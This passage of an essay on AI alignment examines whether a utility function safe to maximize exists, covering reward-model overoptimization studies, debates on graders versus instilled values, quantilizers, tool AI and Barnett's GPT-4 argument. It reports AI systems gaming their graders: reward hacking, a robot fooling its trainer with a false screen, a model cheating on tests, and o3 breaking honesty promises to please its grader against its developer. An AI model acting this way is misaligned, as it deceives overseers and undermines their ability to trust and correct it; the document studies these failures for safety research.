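Here $I$ is the number of bits. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities. $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest average true value that counts as safe. $V_{\text{blind}}$ is roughly the true value an agent would produce by maximizing a function unrelated to what people want, plus a margin for variation in that value. $D$ measures how different two biased coins with these chances of heads would be.

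Suppose $V_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5, $V_{\text{blind}}$ is one in a million, and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. The earlier example with a million plans required only 17 bits because all the plans were available. Here the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to contain a long list of fallback options.

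The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is false of human preferences, since someone who objects to one flooded town will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value. They expect the requirement to remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. But the bound depends on the easiest group to reach. If a capable agent can almost always keep things much as they are, and all such outcomes have the same value, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 9 bits. The result is therefore a serious warning about ambitious goals, but only a weak one about harmless inaction.

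Marklund and colleagues also distinguish an agent that acts at random from one that competently maximizes a random function. A robot with random controls falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. The harm from a badly chosen plan therefore depends on which average it falls back to. The average result of random action may be harmless, while a typical outcome that a capable agent could produce may be a disaster.

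### What experiments have measured

Researchers can use language models to measure what happens when a system maximizes a flawed score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons, then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The other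 was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n* it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 6 for a thousand answers. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

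The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

To apply the first formula to exhaustive search, suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 1,400. It returns to its starting level at $d=5$, or about 200 billion answers. Beyond that, picking the answer with the highest proxy score would be worse than picking one at random. No experiment has gone that far, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating, partly because their models were too weak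 to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Independent normal errors can't produce the falling part of the curve, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the proxies fail on answers unlike those in their training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

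Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for tens of thousands of random or model-written texts mostly looked close to normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring texts found none extreme enough to matter. If a language model produced the best of them 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would rise greatly. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, extreme errors. If the tails are light, the decline Gao and colleagues saw probably arises because the errors depend on the true value, as in the example with the mediocre plans.

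Engineers often penalize KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Using the error distribution from the table above, suppose that one in every thousand of a model's answers has a reward that is too high by more than 10,000, and that the model otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 15 with no benefit to people, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, so the penalty hardly changes.

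Gold scores also decline when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, which used GPT-4's preferences in place of human judgement.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

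$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1% for $M$ itself. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

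Returns to data are therefore very poor. Constants aside, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to its fourth power, which takes 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. By the same rule, 300,000 comparisons are enough for a KL divergence of about 13. Picking the best of $10^{12}$ plans corresponds to a divergence of about 27 and would require several hundred billion comparisons, nearly one for every two plans. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiment, and the theory treats the values of different answers as independent, so better generalization might reduce the number of comparisons needed.

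Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks another model as it trains on the judge's scores. On a medical test unlike the training questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The paper proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the rubric keeps changing during training.

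*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. It cites other 2026 studies in which models met a rubric's literal requirements while their answers got worse overall, or exploited hidden biases in the judge.

These experiments use different tasks, judges and measures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, concludes that they are evidence of shared ways of failing but not of one universal law, which seems right. The experiments make it hard to believe that a learned score that works well on ordinary answers will remain reliable under unlimited search. But they tested scores trained on limited data, so they give little evidence about a function based on ideal reflection.

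### A grader good enough for its agent

Shah replied to Turner that a grader can have flaws as long as its agent can't exploit them. This is most convincing when the agent considers few plans. Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to one plan in a billion, and its agent looks at 10,000 plans chosen at random. The chance that the agent meets any of the wrongly graded plans is about 1 in 100,000. The grader could therefore be adequate for this agent, even though it would be hopeless for AIXI, which considers every plan.

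But a capable agent doesn't choose which plans to consider at random. If its search method makes it a million times as likely to come across plans that fool the grader, it will find about ten of them among the 10,000 it considers. This can happen without the agent intending it, if it looks for high scores in places where errors are common. So a grader that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for another, even if both consider the same number of plans.

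An agent that searches exhaustively finds every error in its grader, so the grader must not give the top score to even one unacceptable plan, however rare or strange. Shah regards a perfect overseer as possible in theory but unrealistic. His reply therefore helps with agents that do not search every plan, but does little to resolve Turner's doubt about finding a grader for AIXI.

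## Whether a safe AI needs such a function

Only an agent that searches exhaustively needs a function that is safe to maximize exhaustively. Turner thinks people shouldn't build such agents, so he considers looking for the function a mistake whether or not the function exists. He would rather give an AI values that guide its search for plans than a score to maximize over all possible plans.

### The boy who wants his mother's approval

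Turner and Baker imagine a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She wants him to take his education seriously, and she can change what he cares about in one of two ways. She can turn him into "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first both boys study. But evaluation-child chooses plans by asking how his mother would rate them, and he gradually learns more about her. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she rates plans slightly higher if they keep her son near the gym. He studies a little less and spends more time there. Eventually he discovers the runes on the blackboard.

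Turner describes value-child's first day at school. His friends start talking about the video game *Fortnite*, and he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in maths class and learn less. Learning now matters to him, so he looks for a way out and asks a friend about problem 3 of the homework as he walks off. He considers only a few plans and never looks for the one that he or anyone else would rate most highly.

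Turner accepts some uses of ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is rating plans in order to have fun, whereas evaluation-child's only aim is a high rating.

Turner also doesn't object to trainers rewarding an AI for good behaviour. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares rewards to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In one example, a trainer watches a robot through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it seems to reach a gold coin. The robot could fool the trainer by putting a screen with a false picture in front of the glass. But if the training has made it want gold coins, it has no reason to fool the trainer, so the trainer's judgement doesn't have to withstand every possible trick.

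### The argument in premises

Turner's case against looking for a safe function runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent can act on values without trying to maximize any evaluation of its plans.
2. If such an agent understands its own thinking, it avoids plans and thoughts that would fool it, because it predicts that falling for them would lead to less of what it values.
3. An agent that avoids these plans doesn't need a function that scores them correctly.
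4. So a safe AI doesn't need a function that is safe to maximize exhaustively.

Premise 1 concerns how an agent chooses. Any behaviour, even a dishwasher's, fits some utility function, but the dishwasher doesn't contain that function or search for its maximum. Turner's main evidence comes from people. He thinks a person's desire for candy consists of thousands of small influences on their decisions. One of these might make them salivate at the word "candy" when they are hungry, but they would still want candy without it.

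To see how premise 2 works, suppose an AI wants diamonds. One of its possible plans contains a message that would convince the AI that the plan yields a billion diamonds, when it yields none. An exhaustive maximizer scores the plan at a billion and carries it out. Turner's agent first considers whether to study the plan at all. It predicts that studying the plan would leave it deceived and without diamonds. It also predicts that spending an hour improving its methods would lead to 1,000 more diamonds, so it does that instead and never reads the message.

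People sometimes manage to avoid situations in which they would behave badly. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays in a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he can keep away from the house and try to change.

Like Dai's imagined judge, Turner's agent has to recognize a dangerous plan before reading it closely. But its task is easier, because it only has to avoid the dangerous plans that its own search would otherwise reach, while the judge has to respond to every possible plan.

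An agent like value-child can still make mistakes. A commenter suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him work harder, and die after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed this could happen. He claims only that value-child isn't looking for such mistakes, whereas evaluation-child deliberately searches for his mother's mistakes.

### Values that are slightly wrong

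Shah's main objection is that values can go wrong too. He imagines "almost-value-child", a boy who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thinks a perfect overseer and instilling exactly the right values are both unrealistic, and he doesn't find it obvious which approach would work better in practice.

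Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. He imagines two people fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink ones and one who prefers white. He thinks both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not.

Shah accepts that some differences are harmless, but not all. For example, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for producing them. Or the AI might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz. In both cases the wrong values would direct the AI's whole search. Premise 2 gives no protection here because, by its own standards, the AI is not fooled and gets exactly what it wants.

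A commenter who sided with Turner answered that a grader adds a second problem. With either design, trainers have to get the AI to want the intended thing. If the intended thing is a high grade, they also need a grader that the AI can't exploit. If the chance of success were 80% for the first task and 5% for the second, and the two were independent, the design with the grader would work 4% of the time and the design without it 80%.

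Shah agreed that this was a good reason to prefer values but thought the two tasks were probably not independent. Both are hard because people can't reliably judge a capable AI's plans. If trainers can't tell real diamonds from pictures, they will instil the wrong value, so the 80% is too high. Being able to judge such plans reliably would also solve much of the problem of building a good grader. The commenter still found values more promising, and Shah still thought the matter unclear.

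Shah also sees an advantage in using graders when people don't yet know what they want. An AI that pursues a grade can help its graders work that out, whereas trainers who instil a value have to decide beforehand what to reward.

On Turner's argument, trainers don't have to do the very hard task of scoring every possible plan well enough to withstand exhaustive search. They still have to find out what their training has made the AI want.

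### Choosing by a score and wanting a high score

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected to premise 1. He thinks human brains choose plans much as graders do. The score is roughly what he calls valence, the feeling that something is a good idea. He considers it almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do. But only a hedonist thinks about how to produce the feeling itself. A person's brain can therefore use a grader to choose plans even though the person doesn't want high grades.

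Byrnes concluded that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never improve, ignore signs that a plan is suspicious, and must evaluate an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion remembered patterns and average their grades. It would work about as well without a few of those patterns, just as a person who lost one small influence on their desire for candy would still want it.

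He also doubted that values prevent exploitation. Suppose an engineer and her AI both want diamonds but have different ideas of what a diamond is. The AI may find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds and she considers a loophole. The conflict is then between the system and the engineer, rather than between two parts of the system, as it is with a grader.

After further discussion, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he opposes agents that optimize only or mainly for the grader's output, not all agents that contain a grader. This makes premise 1 much easier to accept, because it no longer requires a mind without scores. But a safe AI may still need a grader that is good enough for the plans it actually considers.

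### Competition from wider searches

Dai worried that an AI that doesn't search exhaustively, or come as close as it can, would lose a fair contest against one that does. If so, Turner's design might be safe and still fail to protect anyone, because less cautious designs would replace it.

Turner thinks this is backwards, because an exhaustive searcher spends effort generating plans that could fool it, then more effort defending against them. The optimizer's curse gives him some support, since the more thorough competitor would do worse by its own standards if the errors in its scores were heavy-tailed. But an AI that competes for money gets frequent and fairly accurate feedback on how much it makes, so its scores may be reliable enough for a wide search to help. An AI that looks after people's long-term interests has much less to check its scores against.

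In a later discussion, another commenter raised a different problem for narrow searches. An agent with limited computing power has to skip most plans, but nothing ensures that it skips the dangerous ones. If designers improve its model of the world, the agent may get better at finding harmful plans as well as good ones.

A narrow search is not safe in itself either, as Dai's examples from religion suggest. Turner expects some of this in an AI with several values. For example, someone who wants a golden laptop may tell themselves that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help others, because their desire for luxury has distorted their judgment of what would do good. Turner guesses that a smart enough agent would settle such conflicts through bargaining among its values, but no one has shown that this would happen before the agent did something harmful.

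### Safe even if all-powerful

A much stricter standard comes from *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and other subjects. Under this test, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it likes. If it would then do serious harm, they should treat this as a bug, even if the AI is very unlikely ever to have such power. The article compares this to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets aligned in a certain way. The engineers would fix the fault even if no such alignment were due for a century.

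An AI can pass the test without a safe function if it fails safely, even though an all-powerful AI can carry out any plan. It could pause whenever it gains an ability that its programmers haven't approved, or choose only from kinds of plan that they have approved. Such an AI might pass even if it contained a function that would be disastrous to maximize, as long as it reliably stopped in time. But it is hard to write a stopping rule that works for abilities nobody foresaw.

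Turner appeals to the principle behind this test, which is that people should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. Building an agent that searches for flaws in its grader breaks this principle, even if the agent never finds one.

But value-child might not pass the test either. If he knew everything, he would know that the brain surgery would kill him, so he would no longer make that kind of mistake. With unlimited power, however, he could act fully on any fault in his values. Almost-value-child, for example, could make all of humanity take an endless series of impossible exams.

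Christiano raised two objections. First, he said future AI systems will have many parts, and he wondered whether the test requires safety even if one part becomes all-knowing while the others do not. He thought this property would be nice but ambitious to demand. Second, he didn't expect large differences in power to arise without the AI systems noticing, and he thought people could say fairly precisely how small a difference has to be. Another commenter replied that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another and then limit that part or shut down. A third reader observed that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely but had not said it would be safe.

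The two positions are closer than they look. The earlier grader wrongly approves one plan in a billion. Suppose an agent using it normally considers 10,000 plans at random, and the system shuts down once the agent has considered 100,000. The chance of a harmful mistake is then at most about 1 in 10,000, whatever powers the agent has gained. This design uses Christiano's idea that people can say what gap is small enough, and meets the other commenter's demand that the system enforce it. It fails if the agent can get around the counter, or if its search leads it towards the grader's mistakes.

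Training an AI to behave safely in every imaginable situation may also do harm. In his essay on inner and outer alignment, Turner considers an AI that already cares about people. Its trainers search for situations in which it would leave the laboratory without permission, and find one where it would leave because it wrongly believes someone outside is dying. If they penalize it for leaving, it may learn to care less about people in danger. Turner presents this as a possible drawback of demanding extreme robustness, not as a reason to give up such training.

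### Choosing at random from the better plans

Designers could also keep a flawed function and have the AI optimize it less. In 2015 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this, called a quantilizer. It works in three steps.

1. The designers choose a source of plans that they consider fairly safe, such as the plans that human engineers would propose. The source gives each plan $p$ a probability $\gamma(p)$.
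2. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best-scoring ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction $q$.
3. It picks one of the plans it has kept at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If $q$ is 1%, each plan that the quantilizer keeps becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was before. In general, no plan's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/q$. So for any harm $c$ that is never negative,

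$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c]$$

where $E_{\gamma}[c]$ is the average harm from a plan taken straight from the source. Suppose that one in a million of the engineers' plans would cause a disaster. With $q$ at 1%, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices. This holds however badly the scores go wrong, and the designers don't have to know which plans are disastrous.

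A quantilizer can even get better results than exhaustive search. We can see this in the earlier example, where the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, by comparing the average true value of the plan each method chooses.

| How the machine chooses | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the best-scoring 1% | 1.9 | About 1 |
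| The best-scoring of a million plans | 3.4 | 0.05 |

If the errors are normal, the quantilizer achieves just over half the value that exhaustive search would. If the errors have heavy tails, it does about 20 times as well as exhaustive search, because most plans in the top 1% didn't get there through one gigantic error. Someone who doesn't know which kind of error a function has might reasonably accept the smaller gain when errors are normal.

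The guarantee depends on the source of plans. Turner and Baker ask what this source should be, and they doubt that any cut-off would work if the source gave all possible plans the same probability. Risk also builds up over time. If each choice has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a machine that makes 10,000 choices has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

Quantilizers also offer less protection when a task needs a plan that people would almost never propose. Suppose engineers would propose a brilliant plan only once in a trillion attempts. To pick it reliably, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a trillion, and the bound then allows the probability of disaster to rise a trillionfold. If one in a million of the engineers' plans would be disastrous, the bound gives no protection. So quantilizers suit tasks that competent people could nearly do already,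 and are much less suited to the ambitious tasks for which people want a superintelligent machine.

Jeremy Gillen and colleagues use the term soft optimization for methods that stop short of the maximum, and argue that more utility functions lead to good results under these methods than under exhaustive maximization. For example, suppose a function ranks a million equally likely plans sensibly, except that it mistakenly gives the highest scores to 100 harmful ones. Exhaustive maximization always picks a harmful plan. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1% picks at random from the top 10,000 plans, so it picks a harmful one 1% of the time. People could therefore find a usable function even if they could not find one that is safe to maximize, though they would have to accept some risk and a less capable machine.

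### How good an AI's values have to be

Carlsmith thinks a safe AI does not need values fit for arbitrarily hard optimization. Humans may not have such values either. Classical and negative utilitarians would create very different universes with unlimited power, yet they can safely look after each other's children. He would judge an AI by how it behaves with the options it will actually have, including any chance to seize more power.

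Carlsmith's standard conflicts with the omnipotence test, which covers options that the AI may never have. Which standard is better depends partly on how quickly an AI's powers could grow. If they grow slowly enough for people to check its behaviour at each stage, meeting Carlsmith's standard is enough for safety. If they could grow a thousandfold overnight, people would have to know in advance how the AI would behave afterwards, and its real options would start to resemble those in the test.

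*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, also addresses when imperfect values are good enough, and treats handing a task to an AI as a decision under uncertainty. Suppose a council picks the better of two bridge designs 60% of the time. An AI cares slightly too little about appearance, but it predicts strength and cost so well that it picks the better design 90% of the time. The council should let the AI choose, even though the AI's values differ slightly from its own. If the AI can also draw up its own designs, and one in 1,000 would flood the town, the council might reasonably refuse. The AI has more ways to do harm in the second case, even though its values are the same.

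### Whether trained models seek their grader's approval

Turner's proposal requires training that produces something like value-child. But developers reward a model when a grader approves of what it does, which might produce evaluation-child instead. The two are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what language models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows its grader,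 the first copy should favor finishing the task and the second should favor honesty, each against the leadership's preference.

The documents had to name two parties with opposite wishes. In a preliminary experiment that described only one party at a time, a model already trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law favoured a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. When the documents named two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of several specially trained models was trying to please.

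Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of the o3 model that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
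|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, and it followed the grader against the wishes of its developer. Tests on harmless matters of coding style gave similar results. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's wishes was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

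Other models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

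This is evidence against the hope that training with a fallible grader will produce value-child by default. Turner argues that trained agents probably won't end up mainly pursuing reward, and the late version of o3 makes that harder to believe of models trained heavily on automatically graded tasks. But it doesn't show that any model is fully evaluation-child. The experiments measured a tendency in particular coding tasks, and a model can have this tendency without searching for the plan its grader would rate highest. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to serve some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself.

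The tendency may also be hard to remove. Trainers usually correct bad behaviour by penalizing it, but a model whose goal is approval may learn what the grader penalizes and keep the same goal. It would then pass the same tests as a model with the intended values. To produce value-child, trainers would need evidence other than the model's grades, such as its internal activity or experiments that change its beliefs.

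## How optimists and pessimists talk past each other

Arguments about a safe utility function involve four separate questions: whether it exists, whether people could find it, whether they could install it (get an AI to pursue it and nothing else), and whether a safe AI needs it. People have often answered one question while their opponents thought they were answering another. This happened in public disputes in 2012 and 2023, although hardly anyone in either dispute denied that a safe function exists.

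### Karnofsky and the "Friendly" machine

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donating to the institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to ensure that the first AGI had a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky (2012) objected that an AGI set to maximize such a function would be extraordinarily dangerous.

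Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute has built a machine far more intelligent than any person. The institute has a formal argument that the machine's utility function is Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then switches the machine on. Karnofsky put the probability of disaster at over 90%. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no experiments before the machine was switched on.

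Karnofsky quoted a comment in which Dai worried that a proof of safety might be wrong or use a wrong definition of safety. Dai noted that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of research on proofs of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might implement exactly the values they had in mind, and those values could turn out to be catastrophic. Or the function might be "well-specified and safe" while the AGI had a flawed model of the world, as the machine at the dam did.

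That last possibility only makes sense if a safe function can exist. Karnofsky's 90% covers every way the project could fail, and he did not say how much of it came from each. Suppose success requires both a safe function and accurate beliefs, and each has an independent 31% chance. The chance of success is then slightly under 10%, so someone could think that people have almost a one-in-three chance of finding a safe function and still agree with Karnofsky's figure.

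Readers discussed the objection in a thread called *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. One granted that even the most dedicated team might fail, but said that not trying was "even worse" because it would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. This doesn't contradict Karnofsky, who was estimating the danger of a carefully designed AI, not comparing it with the alternative. If careful work gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and careless work gives 1%, the carefully designed machine is ten times as likely to turn out well but still extraordinarily dangerous.

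Another commenter doubted the comparison, because an attempt that nearly succeeds might produce something worse than extinction. A third thought the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to aim for a Friendly one and make a sign error. For example, suppose a universe without minds scores 0, a good future 100 and a world of torment −1,000. A careless project with a 1% chance of a good future and a 99% chance of no minds is worth 1 on average. A careful project with a 10% chance of a good future, a 2% chance of torment and an 88% chance of no minds is worth −10. Nobody in the thread had evidence for a figure like 2%, but anyone who says not trying is worse has to assume such near misses are rare.

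One commenter came closer than anyone else in the thread to denying that a safe function exists, doubting that "friendliness" is a coherent concept and asking what a human-friendly intelligence would be, given that humans themselves don't qualify. If the concept is incoherent, designers can't use it to identify a safe function. But that rules out only one way of finding one, and a plan can be acceptable even if nobody can define friendliness.

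### Whether a tool would avoid the problem

Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best, and the user decides whether to take it. He thought an AGI could likewise calculate which action would maximize some quantity, then describe the action instead of carrying it out. Such a tool might help people work out what a Friendly function would be. His main disagreement with the institute was therefore about whether a safe AI needs such a function.

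Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a planning tool still has to score its answers, and its designers can get the scoring wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the tool answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A tool that scores its answers by their accuracy might give this one. If it scores them by their results instead, it may give people false answers that are useful. Yudkowsky presented both failures as possibilities and argued that "make suggestions" is much easier to say in English than to write as safe mathematics.

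He also said that no general planner would get anywhere near the best answer. At most, it would find a good one, which would depend on its search method as well as its scores. So although both men described AI systems as maximizing something, they disagreed about how much safety people gain by seeing the machine's plan before anyone acts on it, not about exhaustive search.

Yudkowsky seems right that this step doesn't remove the need for good scoring. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, doctors may have to trust it because they can't check the sequence. But when users can check a tool's plans, as drivers can check a route, its scoring doesn't have to be nearly as good as that of an agent that acts alone.

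### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He addressed Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, and distinguished three achievements.

1. An AI understands human values. It may still lie about them or say nothing.
2. People have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is.
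3. An AI cares about producing good outcomes.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected the first to be the hard part, and that the third was still unsolved. His argument concerned the second, which MIRI had called the value identification problem. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words were ambiguous. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a similar model that handled more than text whether an outcome was good or bad. Its answers could serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement.

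He had evidence that MIRI once expected this to be difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a device grants the wish in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Soares described how Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. MIRI wrote in its technical agenda from the same year that writing out what an AI's operators intend was "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks.

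Barnett has a good case on this historical point. Soares said the broom's first problem was that its objective left out other things Mickey cared about, and GPT-4 could easily have listed those. But the agenda referred to writing values out by hand. It recommended that machines learn them from data instead, which is roughly how GPT-4 acquired its common sense.

A more important problem is that Barnett also described value identification as specifying a utility function "that can be optimized safely", which demands far more than matching an average person's judgement. A function could agree with the average person about every plan anyone has ever considered and still give its top score to a disastrous plan nobody has thought of. Barnett's evidence is about whether people can find a function that judges familiar cases well, but his description makes it sound like evidence that they can find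 one that is safe to maximize.

### Prediction, preference and a phone call

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of that detail into the AI's goals, which is much harder than getting it into its knowledge. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect that anyone will.

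Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that AI wouldn't understand people. He was talking about whether people could write down or obtain a utility function, while Yudkowsky was talking about whether they could install one in an AI, so both could be right.

Another participant restated the disagreement in terms of program length. If human values take many bits to specify, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. But once GPT-4 exists, a very short program can call it and ask what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. A critic replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve any part of alignment.

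The phone call shows that a short pointer is not enough. But, as another participant objected, a language model has real advantages over a stranger on the phone, who would lack context and think far too slowly to advise on every decision. At ten minutes a call, asking about a million plans would take 19 years. A model could evaluate them all, but searching that many plans is also far more likely than making a few phone calls to turn up one that the evaluator wildly overrates.

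Other commenters argued about how to install values in an AI. One pointed out that as an AI learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of what it knows, including the wrong ones. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify human values and 990 to specify some harmful goal that earns the same reward in training. If each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging, the harmful goal is 1,024 times as likely. A more knowledgeable AI might need only 40 bits for human values and 30 for the harmful goal, but the harmful goal would still be 1,024 times as likely. Better understanding improves the odds of human values emerging only if it shortens their description more than it shortens those of rival goals.

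Someone else asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them in some sense. The question was fair, because training a model on prediction doesn't settle what goes on inside it, and in 2023 nobody could examine a model's motives well enough to tell. That uncertainty counts equally against confident claims on either side.

### Two meanings of "human values"

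Steven Byrnes thought people in the debate were using "human values" in two ways. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or about what they would do in various situations. GPT-4 or a random person can answer such questions. MIRI meant something like the output of coherent extrapolated volition, and to work that out, an AI would have to come up with new moral ideas and arguments. Byrnes thought this was about as hard as making scientific discoveries independently, and far beyond GPT-4. He also wasn't sure that MIRI's definition was coherent.

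Suppose a model trained in 1850 could perfectly predict what British voters, all of them men, would say about their values. It would probably have predicted opposition to votes for women. The model would have captured the voters' values by Barnett's definition, but by MIRI's it may have captured a mistake they would have corrected if they had known more and thought for longer.

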